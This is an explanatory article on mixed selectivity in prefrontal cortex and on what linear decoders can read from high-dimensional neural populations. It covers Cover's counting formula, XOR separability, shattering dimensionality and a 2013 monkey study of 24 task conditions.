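# Mixed selectivity and what decoding from high-dimensional neural populations shows

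## Firing rates, linear decoders and mixed selectivity

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on more than one of the things an experimenter varies, such as which picture an animal sees and what the animal must do with it. Such neurons are common in prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports planning, rule-following and other flexible behaviour. They complicate a standard method of neuroscience, in which researchers train a simple classifier on the activity of many neurons. If the classifier can tell one kind of trial from another, researchers usually infer something about what the brain area represents. But when many neurons mix the variables nonlinearly, each in its own way, the classifier can sort the experimental situations into almost any two groups, including groups that have no meaning for the animal.

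Reports of mixed responses in prefrontal cortex date from the 1990s and 2000s, but for years physiologists found them hard to interpret. The traditional view was that each cortical neuron carried one message, such as "leftward motion", and Miller and Fusi (2013) recall in *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind* that neurons that didn't fit this view seemed "weird". In 2000 Earl Miller and John Duncan had to defend a result in which about 30 percent of prefrontal neurons seemed to take part in one task, sorting images into categories. According to SciTechDaily, sceptics scoffed at the idea that the brain would devote so many cells to it. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue in *Why neurons mix* that such high proportions support mixed selectivity, because a demanding task engages roughly 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, and if each cell had only one function, a monkey would run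 out of capacity after two or three tasks. The idea still met resistance, and Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) report in *Mixed selectivity* that a critic at a major meeting accused one of them of turning cortex into "a bowl of porridge".

### Population activity as a point in space

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of pulses it emits per second. If an experimenter records N neurons at once, their firing rates form a list of N numbers called the population vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For example, two neurons firing at 12 and 30 pulses per second give the point (12, 30) in a plane. Distances, directions and flat surfaces follow the same rules in a space with 200 axes, one for each of 200 neurons, as they do in two dimensions.

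A condition is one combination of the values the experiment varies, such as picture A shown in context 1. Repeated trials of one condition never produce exactly the same rates, so each condition yields a cloud of points, with the average response at its centre. Noise makes two conditions hard to tell apart only if it spreads the clouds along the direction that separates them. Fusi and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons whose shared fluctuations are much larger than the differences between conditions. The conditions remain easy to distinguish because the fluctuations are at right angles to those differences.

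The same picture applies to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygenation. Each axis is then a voxel, a block of tissue more than two millimetres on a side, instead of a single cell.

### What a linear decoder does

A linear decoder cuts the space in two with a flat boundary: a line if there are two neurons, a plane if there are three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent beyond that. It multiplies each firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

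w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N > θ

A linear decoder returns one label if the weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates exceeds a threshold, and the other label if it doesn't. For example, if one neuron is driven by sound at the left ear and another by sound at the right, a decoder with weights of +1 and −1 and a threshold of zero identifies which sound is louder.

A training algorithm fits a linear decoder's weights to trials that the experimenter has labeled. These weights do not reliably show where the information is. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a voxel carrying only noise can receive a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels noise that it shares with an informative voxel.

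With many neurons, a decoder has many weights to adjust and can fit noise in the training trials, so its accuracy on those trials can be high even when the activity contains no information about the labels. Cross-validation guards against this. The researcher divides the trials into parts, trains the decoder on all parts but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The researcher then averages the test accuracies and compares the result with chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach, which is 50 percent for two equally frequent labels.

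A variable is decodable when a decoder's accuracy on held-out trials exceeds chance by more than luck would explain. An accuracy of 60 percent can meet this modest standard, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that it is then difficult to tell whether the errors come from noisy, incomplete measurement or from activity patterns that no linear boundary separates.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

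The information a linear decoder can read depends on how individual neurons respond. The table gives invented firing rates, in pulses per second, for three neurons in an experiment with two pictures and two contexts.

| Selectivity of the neuron | Picture A, context 1 | Picture A, context 2 | Picture B, context 1 | Picture B, context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Linear mixed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
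| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The neuron with pure selectivity responds to the picture but not to the context. The linear mixed neuron responds to both, and its rate is a sum of separate contributions: a baseline of 10, plus 10 for picture B, plus 5 for context 2. The nonlinear mixed neuron's rate can't be written as such a sum. It fires at 5 for picture A in either context and for picture B in context 1, so a sum would predict 5 for picture B in context 2, but the neuron fires at 25.

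Statisticians call this departure from a sum an interaction, and researchers look for it with an analysis of variance. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* notes that the interaction can take many forms. A familiar example is the "grandmother cell", which responds to one combination of features but to none of those features alone.

Tye and colleagues show that a simple circuit can produce a nonlinear response. Two input neurons, one selective for the cue and one for the context, send current to a third neuron, which fires only when the total current exceeds a threshold, at a rate proportional to the excess. If either input alone exceeds the threshold, the third neuron can work in its linear range, where the two contributions add. If the inputs exceed the threshold only together, the neuron fires only for the combination of cue and context. Nonlinear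 processes in dendrites and synapses can have similar effects.

The use of the term "mixed selectivity" has shifted somewhat. In 2016, Fusi and colleagues used it for responses to combinations of variables that can't be predicted from the responses to each variable alone, which covers only the nonlinear kind. Tye and colleagues use it for both linear and nonlinear mixing.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, write that features almost always mix nonlinearly to some degree across sensory, decision-making and motor areas. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* reports exceptions even in prefrontal cortex, in neurons that carried both spatial and reward information when a second cue appeared. An analysis of variance found little sign of an interaction between the two.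 Whether neurons mix linearly or nonlinearly matters for decoding because a linear decoder takes a weighted sum of firing rates. If each rate is a sum of separate effects of the variables, the decoder's output is too. So however many pure and linear mixed neurons a researcher records, a linear decoder cannot extract from them a grouping that depends on how the variables combine. A varied set of nonlinear mixed neurons makes such groupings available.

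### Why the decoders are linear, and what researchers conclude

Neuroscientists mostly avoid classifiers more powerful than a linear decoder because these can extract information that the brain would need further processing to use. The retina, for example, contains all the visual information that an animal can act on, but in a form that the rest of the visual system has to unpack. A classifier of unlimited power could do that unpacking itself, so its success would reveal little about the area under study. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, which a single neuron can roughly do. If the decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron connected to enough of the population could in principle pick up the same information in one step. Many researchers call such information "explicit". The model is crude because real neurons also process their inputs nonlinearly, but Fusi and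 colleagues defend it as a conservative benchmark.

Researchers commonly treat the successful decoding of information from patterns of activity as strong evidence about what the patterns represent. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum". Their examples come from leading laboratories. One team decoded the identity and category of objects from monkey inferior temporal cortex about 125 milliseconds after the object appeared, and presented the method as a way to characterise the information represented in a cortical area. *Canonical template tracking*, a more recent account of such methods, likewise treats above-chance decoding as revealing what the brain represents. Some researchers, however, decode only to find out where or when a brain area takes part in a process, for example whether visual cortex keeps a stimulus in memory after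 it has gone.

The dictum depends on the similarity between a linear decoder and a downstream neuron, which Ritchie and colleagues think is too weak to support it. A linear decoder will use any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can detect, whether or not the brain uses it. They cite fMRI work in which a classifier identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, even though the latter is specialised for motion. The coarse resolution of fMRI probably partly explains this ranking, so it does not apply directly to recordings of single neurons.

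Mixed selectivity raises a related problem that finer measurement would not remove. Researchers favored linear decoders because these decoders cannot perform nonlinear computations themselves. But neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity have already performed such computations, so a linear decoder applied to them has much of the flexibility that made researchers distrust nonlinear decoders.

### Decodable, represented and used

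Researchers in this field often conflate the claims that a variable is decodable, that it is used and that it is represented. A variable is decodable if an experimenter can extract it from a recording. Saying that it is used is a causal claim that the information in this activity affects the animal's later processing or behaviour. Saying that it is represented claims more than decodability, and on most definitions it implies that the information plays a role in how the brain works. For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, activity represents information if it has the function of conveying that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

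Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, set out what evidence for representation can consist of. They distinguish four properties:

- sensitivity, meaning that the activity carries information about the feature;
- specificity, meaning that changes in the feature account for much of the variation in the activity;
- invariance, meaning that once the feature is fixed, other features make no further difference;
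- functionality, meaning that the brain uses the activity as a source of information about the feature.

Decoding accuracy approximates sensitivity but not specificity. Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity as I(s;r)/H(s) and specificity as I(s;r)/H(r), where s is the feature and r is the neural response. H is the uncertainty about a quantity (its entropy, in bits), and I(s;r) is how much knowing either s or r reduces uncertainty about the other.

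A decoder's score does not distinguish a neuron that responds only to the picture from one that also responds to the context, as the first two neurons in the table show. Suppose that the four conditions are equally frequent and that there is no noise. The identity of the picture then carries one bit of information, and either neuron's firing rate is enough to identify it, so both neurons have a sensitivity of 1 and a decoder scores 100 percent on both. The pure neuron has two possible rates, which amount to one bit of variation, so its specificity for the picture is also 1. The linear mixed neuron has four possible rates, which amount to two bits, so its specificity is one half.

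Showing that the brain uses decodable information takes more than successful decoding. The strongest evidence comes from interventions. When experimenters stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area that prefer one direction of motion, monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. A weaker approach compares correct trials with errors. Ritchie and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment in which the category of a shape could be decoded from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex in humans. In the lateral occipital complex, the category was decodable on correct trials but not on incorrect ones, while early visual cortex showed no such difference. This suggests that only the lateral occipital signal guided the response, though a signal can vary with behaviour without driving it. Activity may also spread from one area into a neighbour that plays no part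 in the task, and a decoder trained on the neighbour would still succeed.

### What "almost any variable" covers

An experimenter could divide the table's four conditions into two groups, with picture A in context 1 and picture B in context 2 in one group and the remaining two conditions in the other. The animal may never have needed this grouping, but a linear decoder can still read it out, just as it reads out the picture, if there are enough neurons with varied nonlinear mixed selectivity and the noise is tolerable. Decoding the picture successfully is therefore weak evidence that the population is specialized for pictures.

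The claim that almost any variable can be decoded from prefrontal cortex is defensible only for variables that group the conditions sampled in the experiment, where those conditions affect the recorded population. If a coin toss in another building has no effect on the neurons and no connection with anything that does, their activity contains no information about it, and mixed selectivity cannot create any.

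Fusi and colleagues stress that the dimensionality of neural responses (the number of axes needed to locate them) cannot exceed the number of distinct conditions, however many neurons the experimenter records. They discuss a task in which monkeys reached towards 27 targets. If each set of three neighbouring directions evokes nearly the same response, the experiment has about nine distinct conditions, not 27, and no decoder could reliably separate directions within a set. A circuit also cannot mix every variable at once. Tye and colleagues calculate that covering all possible mixtures would take a combinatorially large number of neurons, and they suggest that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables mix at a given time.

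The same grouping of conditions can also be described in more than one way. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on the ripeness of apples in which red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not. A decoder trained to detect ripeness may succeed on activity that carries only information about colour. Testing it on more apples of the same kind would not expose the mistake, so the experimenter would need to include green apples that are ripe.

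## Why nonlinear mixing makes most groupings of conditions separable

The smallest experiment in which nonlinear mixing matters has two variables with two values each. Let a be −1 for picture A and +1 for picture B, and let b be −1 for context 1 and +1 for context 2. The four conditions are then the corners of a square. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four conditions "yes" or "no". Swapping the two labels doesn't change the dichotomy, so each dichotomy corresponds to two labellings.

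### Fourteen labellings out of sixteen

Suppose that a decoder receives two neurons, one whose rate follows a and one whose rate follows b. It answers "yes" if w₁a + w₂b > θ, so it cuts the square with a straight line. Fourteen labellings allow such a cut:

- two give all four conditions the same label;
- eight single out one corner;
- four follow the picture or the context.

The remaining two are the exclusive-or (XOR), which is true here when a and b differ, and its negation. To read out XOR, the decoder must answer "yes" at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1):

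w₁ − w₂ > θ and −w₁ + w₂ > θ

Adding these gives 0 > 2θ, so the threshold must be negative. The decoder must also answer "no" at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1):

w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ and −w₁ − w₂ ≤ θ

Adding these gives 0 ≤ 2θ, so the threshold cannot be negative. No weights satisfy all four conditions, and the same argument with the signs reversed rules out the negation.

Recording more neurons with pure or linear mixed selectivity does not help, because any weighted sum of their rates still has the form c + ua + vb.

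### Adding a neuron that responds to the product

Adding a third neuron whose response follows the product ab, which is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ, moves the four conditions to (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). These points no longer lie in a plane. They are the corners of a tetrahedron, so a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest.

To see that all 16 labellings are now readable, write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1 and look for a function

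f(a, b) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

that takes the required value in every condition. This is a set of four equations with four unknowns, and it always has exactly one solution. The numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the decoder's weights, and −c₀ is its threshold. For XOR the solution is a weight of −1 on the product neuron and zero on the other two.

The neuron can respond to more than the product. The nonlinear mixed neuron in the earlier table fired at 25 pulses per second for picture B in context 2 and at 5 otherwise, so its rate is 10 + 5a + 5b + 5ab. A decoder can isolate the 5ab term by adding the rate of the pure neuron in the same table and subtracting twice the linear mixed neuron's. The result is −5 for picture A in context 1 and picture B in context 2, and −15 for the other two conditions, so a threshold of −10 separates the groups.

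### Random connections supply the missing term

A firing threshold can produce a term in ab without any special mechanism for multiplication. For example, a neuron might compute the sum 2a + b and fire in proportion to the amount by which the sum exceeds zero. The sum takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the neuron's rates are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The coefficient of ab in any set of four rates is the sum of the two rates for which a and b agree, minus the sum of the two for which they differ, all divided by four. Here it is (3 + 0 − 1 − 0)/4 = 0.5.

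With weights u and v and a threshold of zero, the coefficient is half the smaller of the two weights, ignoring signs. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range are almost never exactly zero, so such a neuron almost always has an ab term. But if the threshold is so low that the neuron fires in every condition, its response is linear and the term vanishes. A neuron that is either on or off has an ab term only if its threshold separates one condition from the other three. With a threshold of zero, it responds only to the input with the larger weight, like a pure neuron.

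In *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*, Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010) used random connections to build a network that performs rule-based tasks. The network holds the current rule as an attractor, a self-sustaining pattern of activity, and an event such as a cue moves it to another pattern. The same event must lead to different patterns under different rules. Each model neuron thresholds a weighted sum of its inputs, so it has the same limits as a linear decoder and needs inputs that respond to combinations of event and rule. These inputs come from neurons with random connections to both the recurrent network and the sensory inputs. On average, Rigotti and colleagues needed only three times as many of these neurons as a purpose-built design would use. The number needed grew linearly with the number of events and mental states, as long as each neuron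 responded to a large proportion of events.

Engineers use the same principle in reservoir computing, in which a fixed, randomly connected network transforms the input and training adjusts only a simple readout. Zhang and Vargas (2023), in *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications*, trace the first prototype to a 1995 model of prefrontal cortex by Dominey, who left the recurrent connections fixed because adjusting them took too much computation. Because random mixing requires no training, a decoder can read out a grouping from a population even if neither learning nor evolution prepared the population for that grouping.

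### Cover's count

With four conditions one can check every labelling by hand. For larger experiments there is a formula, which the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take P points and a linear decoder with N weights and no separate threshold, so that it compares the weighted sum with zero. If the points are in general position, which roughly means that they do not line up in any special way, the number of labellings that the decoder can produce is

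C(P, N) = 2 × Σ (P − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to N − 1

The formula follows from adding the points one at a time. Each labelling that a boundary can produce for the first P points can be extended to a new point with at least one label. Both labels are possible if a boundary that produces the old labelling can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through the point removes one degree of freedom, so there are C(P, N − 1) such labellings. Therefore C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1). Applying this step repeatedly, starting from a single point with two labellings, gives the sum.

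There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways to sort 24 conditions into two labelled groups, and the share that a linear decoder can produce rises steeply with its number of weights.

| Weights (N) | Readable labellings of 24 conditions | Share of all labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 781,312 | 4.7% |
| 12 | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 16 | 15,995,904 | 95.3% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

A threshold works like one more weight on a constant input. The two-neuron decoder from the XOR example therefore has N = 3, and the formula gives C(4, 3) = 14. Adding the product neuron makes N = 4 and gives C(4, 4) = 16, which matches the direct count.

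### General position, and why pure selectivity violates it

Points are in general position for a decoder with N weights if every set of N or fewer of them is linearly independent, meaning that no point in the set is a weighted sum of the others. For a decoder with a threshold in three-dimensional space, this means that no three points lie on a line and no four lie in a plane. Randomly placed points are almost surely in general position.

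Pure selectivity violates this condition in a factorial design, which crosses the values of several variables. With purely selective neurons, changing the context moves the population vector by the same amount in the same direction whichever picture is on the screen. The four combinations of two pictures and two contexts therefore form a parallelogram, which lies in a plane however many neurons the researcher records. Using the number of recorded neurons as N would overstate what a decoder can do. The same is true for neurons that mix the variables linearly.

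Even with the true number of dimensions, Cover's formula can overstate how many labellings are linearly separable. Three binary variables give eight conditions, which purely selective neurons place at the corners of a box. With three dimensions and a threshold, N = 4, and the formula gives 128 separable labellings out of 256. The actual number is 104, because the formula requires that no four points lie in the same plane, and the four corners of each face do.

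The same reasoning applies to the table above. Suppose the 24 conditions combine an ordered pair of different pictures, drawn from a set of four, with one of two tasks. Purely selective neurons can use three dimensions for the first picture, three for the second and one for the task, and the threshold adds an eighth weight. A linear decoder can then read out at most 4.7 percent of the groupings, as in the table's first row, however many neurons the population has. The other 16 dimensions have to come from neurons that respond to combinations.

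According to Fusi and colleagues, these neurons' responses must be diverse as well as nonlinear, because a hundred neurons with the same nonlinear response together add only one dimension.

### Embedding and shattering dimensionality

Embedding dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to locate all the condition-average population vectors. It is two for the square and three for the tetrahedron. Fusi and colleagues define it as the rank of a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per condition. Because rank is measured from the point of zero activity, it can be one higher than the dimension of the shape the points form. This is why some accounts give the maximum for P conditions as P and others as P − 1.

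The gap in dimensionality between pure and mixed selectivity widens quickly as experiments add variables or values. If each of n variables has k values, there are kⁿ conditions, but the responses of purely selective neurons span at most n(k − 1) + 1 dimensions, counting the offset from zero. Two variables with ten values each give 100 conditions and at most 19 dimensions. Five variables with four values each give 1,024 conditions and at most 16 dimensions.

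Embedding dimensionality can exceed the number of variables that the activity reflects. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes it from intrinsic dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on the surface where the activity lies. A curved potato crisp has two intrinsic dimensions but three embedding dimensions. In mice, the activity of thalamic neurons that track head direction falls on a loop with one intrinsic dimension and potentially many embedding dimensions. A linear decoder benefits from the embedding dimensions, so even a population that encodes a single variable can make many groupings separable if its activity follows a strongly curved path.

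Shattering dimensionality directly measures how separable the groupings are. The name comes from machine learning, where a classifier "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. Researchers train a linear decoder on many or all of the possible dichotomies of the conditions. Some then count the dichotomies on which the decoder passes a criterion, and others average its accuracy across dichotomies. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call the underlying property flexibility, the capacity of a representation to let a linear readout produce many different dichotomies.

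Studies often restrict the measure to balanced dichotomies, which split the conditions into two equal groups, so chance is 50 percent if all conditions are equally frequent. Three binary variables give eight conditions and 35 balanced dichotomies. Purely selective neurons make only seven of these perfectly separable: the three variables themselves and four majority votes among them, in some cases with signs reversed. If the conditions span all seven possible dimensions, all 35 are separable.

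Average decoding accuracy over dichotomies can be well above 50 percent even if few of them are fully separable. For example, if we start with the dichotomy for the first variable and swap one condition from each side, a decoder that uses only the first variable still classifies six of the eight conditions correctly.

### Why new trials of the same conditions offer no protection

Researchers test decoders on held-out trials to check that they have not fitted noise. If an experimenter labels each trial by a coin toss, a decoder with enough neurons can learn the labels perfectly on the training trials, because random fluctuations in neural activity scatter the trials into general position. The fluctuations are different on new trials, so accuracy there falls to chance.

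Suppose instead that the experimenter tosses a coin once for each of the 24 conditions and gives all trials of a condition the same label. These labels are just as meaningless to the animal, but if the population has full dimensionality and modest noise, the decoder will also succeed on the held-out trials. Each condition has its own reliable pattern of activity, so a new trial produces activity close to that of earlier trials of the same condition, on the same side of the decoder's boundary. The training data include every condition, so the decoder has to learn only which side each one belongs on.

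The clearest case is a population with one neuron for each condition. A decoder can read out any grouping by giving a weight of 1 to the neurons for the conditions in the group and 0 to the rest, so it works as a lookup table. Populations with varied mixed selectivity also allow this, though less obviously, because each condition's pattern is spread over many neurons.

Fusi and colleagues propose estimating dimensionality by counting the groupings that a decoder can still read out on new trials. Success on held-out trials shows that the conditions evoke reproducibly different activity and that a flat boundary can divide them into the chosen groups. Showing that the grouping has any special status in the brain requires other evidence, such as a test on conditions left out of the decoder's training.

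### Noise, margins, neurons and trials

Cover's formula concerns whether a separating boundary exists and does not account for how close the points lie to it. If the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest condition average, is small compared with the noise, the decoder will often be wrong.

Noise can make one separable grouping much harder to decode than another. Suppose each of the three neurons in the earlier table fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 2 pulses per second. The XOR decoder adds two neurons' rates and subtracts twice the third's, so its output has a standard deviation of 2√6, or about 4.9. The condition averages lie 5 from the threshold, so about 15 percent of trials fall on the wrong side. The picture can be decoded from the pure neuron alone with an error rate below 1 percent, because that neuron's averages are also 5 from the threshold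 but its standard deviation is only 2.

Recording more neurons can reduce errors. If a researcher records nine such sets of three neurons with independent noise and sums the nine outputs, the error rate for XOR falls to about 0.1 percent. Fluctuations that the neurons share do not average out, but they cause no errors if they lie parallel to the boundary.

Adding neurons without adding trials causes a different problem, because a boundary fitted to few trials may classify new ones poorly. Fusi and colleagues illustrate this with six training trials from two neurons that respond to sounds at the left and right ear. The boundary that fits those six trials misclassifies a considerable share of later ones. Fitting the boundary to the difference between the two neurons' responses gives a better result from the same trials.

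Noise that enters before the mixing can disrupt it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that adding noise to the input of a reservoir model of prefrontal cortex reduced every kind of selectivity, but the number of units with the most complex selectivity fell fastest. The model's task performance declined along with its mixed selectivity. A real population may therefore contain reliable information about individual variables while their combinations are too noisy to decode.

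### The trade-off between discrimination and generalization

A population that separates similar conditions more strongly may also separate noisy versions of one condition more strongly. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied this trade-off in a model where a layer of randomly connected nonlinear neurons receives several sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context. Discrimination here means responding differently to similar inputs, and generalization means responding consistently to noisy variations of the same input. This is a narrower sense of generalization than a decoder's success on conditions it has never seen.

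A simplified layer shows why separating similar inputs also amplifies noise. Its neurons are either on or off, with a threshold of zero and normally distributed random weights. If two input patterns of +1s and −1s differ in a fraction δ of their entries, they produce different responses in a fraction arccos(1 − 2δ)/π of the neurons. Unrelated inputs differ in half their entries and produce different responses in half the neurons, so the layer moves them no further apart. Inputs that differ in 10 percent of their entries produce different responses in about 20 percent of the neurons, which helps a decoder tell them apart. But noise that flips only 1 percent of the entries changes about 6 percent of the responses, so the layer amplifies the noise more than the difference between the inputs.

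Barak and colleagues found that sparser neurons, which respond to a smaller fraction of inputs, separate similar inputs better but also amplify noise more. The best fraction depended on the task and was close to one tenth in the realistic cases they analysed. Rigotti and colleagues' model of task rules instead had each neuron respond to a large proportion of events, which kept the number of neurons low. The results do not conflict, because Rigotti's concerns the number of neurons and Barak's concerns the accuracy of a readout under noise, but a brain area may not be able to optimise both.

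The fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, faces the same trade-off. About 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells receive apparently random combinations of olfactory inputs. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* notes that if only one Kenyon cell responded to each odour, the fly could distinguish no more than 2,000 odours and would miss an odour whenever that cell failed to respond. Computational work also suggests that responses vary more from trial to trial when fewer than 10 percent of the cells are active. A moderately sparse code avoids the worst of both problems.

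One tenth is not the best for every task, however. Older theories of such layers assumed that the task was to tell random stimuli apart. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* extends the theory to smooth movements, where similar inputs require similar outputs, and shows that the best code for them is substantially denser.

Ostojic and Fusi describe a range of possible geometries. At one extreme, random patterns of activity allow a readout to produce many dichotomies but generalize poorly. At the other, a population that varies only along the dimension relevant to the task generalizes well but supports little else. In some arrangements between these extremes, each variable changes the activity along its own direction, which preserves several variables and still allows good generalization. The presence of mixed selectivity is therefore not enough to establish how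 readable arbitrary groupings are in a particular brain area, which has to be measured.

### Reliable coding as another reason to mix

The theory so far suggests that neurons mix variables because this lets downstream neurons respond in many different ways. Johnston and colleagues give a different reason, which is that mixing makes the code more resistant to noise without using more energy. This reason applies even if no downstream neuron ever needs an unusual grouping.

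Their stimuli have K features with n possible values each. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of values of O features and is otherwise silent, and there is a neuron for every such combination. A code of order 1 is what they call pure, a term that for them also includes linear mixing. They define energy as the sum of the neurons' squared responses. Take two shapes and two colours:

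- In the code of order 1, one neuron responds to squares, one to triangles, one to red and one to blue. A red square activates two neurons. Changing its colour switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance between the two patterns is 2, for an energy of 2.
- In the code of order 2, each neuron responds to one combination, such as red squares. Every stimulus activates a single neuron. Any change again switches one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance is still 2, but the energy is only 1.

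In general, the squared distance between the most similar patterns, divided by the energy, is 2O/K, so it rises steadily with the order of the code, O, whatever the number of values per feature. The neurons could use the energy they save to fire more strongly, which would move the patterns further apart relative to the noise.

Mixing can greatly reduce errors. With three features of five values each and a signal-to-noise ratio of 9, Johnston and colleagues' approximate formula gives about one error in 700 stimuli for the pure code and one in 80 million for the fully mixed code. The fully mixed code needs 125 neurons instead of 15, and neurons consume energy even when they are silent. Even when Johnston and colleagues include that energy, they find that some mixed code separates stimuli better than the pure one once the total energy budget reaches n²K².

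When the fully mixed code makes an error, it is as likely to confuse a stimulus with a very different one as with a close neighbour. Codes with less mixing therefore perform better at low energy when large errors matter more than small ones, as they do in judging an angle. Input noise that only shifts a stimulus to a nearby value affects all the codes equally, but noise that can shift it further may produce more errors in some of the more mixed codes. The calculations also assume an ideal decoder, which a downstream brain area may not have.

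To distinguish this account from the one based on flexible readout, Johnston and colleagues looked for mixing where it would bring no useful flexibility. They reanalysed recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of parietal cortex, in monkeys sorting visual motion into categories. The experiment also varied a second feature, independent of the category in both meaning and behaviour, so combining the two would not have helped the animals respond. The neurons still mixed them nonlinearly. This fits the reliable-coding account, but the area might instead mix its inputs by default, for use in other tasks.

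The two accounts are compatible, since both benefits come from spreading the conditions over more dimensions. But they lead to different interpretations of a decodable XOR. If a brain area mixes variables to protect them from noise, arbitrary groupings such as XOR become decodable as a side effect, so being able to decode them isn't evidence that the animal has ever needed them.

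## The 2013 prefrontal study of 24 task conditions

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) measured how many groupings of task conditions a linear decoder could read from prefrontal recordings that Warden and Miller had made in two monkeys. With enough neurons, the decoder could sort the experiment's 24 conditions into two groups in every possible way. It could read fewer groupings on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake.

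A monkey began each trial by grasping a bar and fixing its gaze on the centre of a screen. It saw one object, waited through a delay, saw a second, different object and waited again. What came next depended on the task:

- In the recognition task, the monkey saw a test sequence. It had to release the bar if the sequence matched the one it remembered, and otherwise hold on until a matching sequence appeared.
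- In the recall task, the monkey saw three objects at once, including the two it remembered, and had to look at those two in their original order.

The two tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions across the two tasks. During the delay after the first object, there were only eight conditions because the second object had not yet appeared.

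The data came from 237 neurons in area 46, a part of lateral prefrontal cortex. Most were selective for at least one of the three variables (first object, second object and task) at some point in the trial, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to object C when it came first, more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

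### Removing a variable from every neuron

Physiologists usually test whether a neuron is selective for the task by comparing its average response over all recall trials with its average over all recognition trials. Each average covers twelve pairs of objects, so it can hide differences that appear only for some pairs. To test whether a decoder could use those differences, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues added noise to each neuron's responses so that its averages for the two tasks became equal, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a decoder to read the task from the population's altered responses.

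For example, the nonlinear mixed neuron in the earlier table fires at 25 pulses per second for picture B in context 2 and at 5 otherwise, so its average rate is 5 in context 1 and 15 in context 2. Adding 10 to its rate on every context 1 trial makes both averages 15, and the usual test then finds no selectivity for context. But the neuron now fires at 15 for both pictures in context 1, and at 5 and 25 for the two pictures in context 2. A decoder that classifies a trial as context 2 only when the rate exceeds 20 is therefore right in three of the four conditions.

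In the unaltered recordings, decoding accuracy peaked near 100 percent for the task and for both objects. All three variables could still be decoded after the team removed each one from every neuron in this way, and accuracy improved as the decoder received more neurons. The results were similar when the team instead subtracted the linear part of each neuron's mixed selectivity.

After the removal, decoding accuracy for the task started at chance and rose during the trial because of how the method works. Before the first object appears, only the task distinguishes the conditions, so equalizing the averages removes all the information. There are four conditions per task after the first object and twelve after the second, so a decoder has more differences to use after each object.

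Equalizing the averages also limits how accurately a single linear decoder can distinguish recall from recognition. If every neuron has the same average over the twelve recall conditions as over the twelve recognition conditions, the two sets of points in population space have the same centre. A flat boundary cannot separate all the recall points from all the recognition points, because the shared centre would have to lie on both sides. It must therefore misplace at least one condition, and if noise is low and the conditions are equally frequent, its accuracy cannot exceed 23 out of 24, or about 96 percent. The limit is seven out of eight during the first delay and one out of two before the first object appears.

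A decoder that combines several boundaries can avoid this limit, for example by first identifying the condition and then looking up its task. The removal analysis is therefore good evidence that a population can carry information about a variable even when it doesn't show up in any single neuron's average activity, but weaker evidence that one downstream neuron could extract all of that information in a single step.

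### Counting the readable groupings

The second analysis used the unaltered responses. The team trained linear classifiers on labellings of the 24 conditions and used cross-validation to estimate N_c, the number of the 2²⁴ possible labellings that a classifier could implement.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a population of purely selective neurons with the same noise level as the real ones. In both populations, N_c rose with the number of neurons and then levelled off.

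| Delay period | Conditions | Labellings readable from the recorded responses | Labellings readable from simulated pure neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first object | 8 | all 256 | fewer |
| After the second object | 24 | all 16,777,216 | fewer than 256 |

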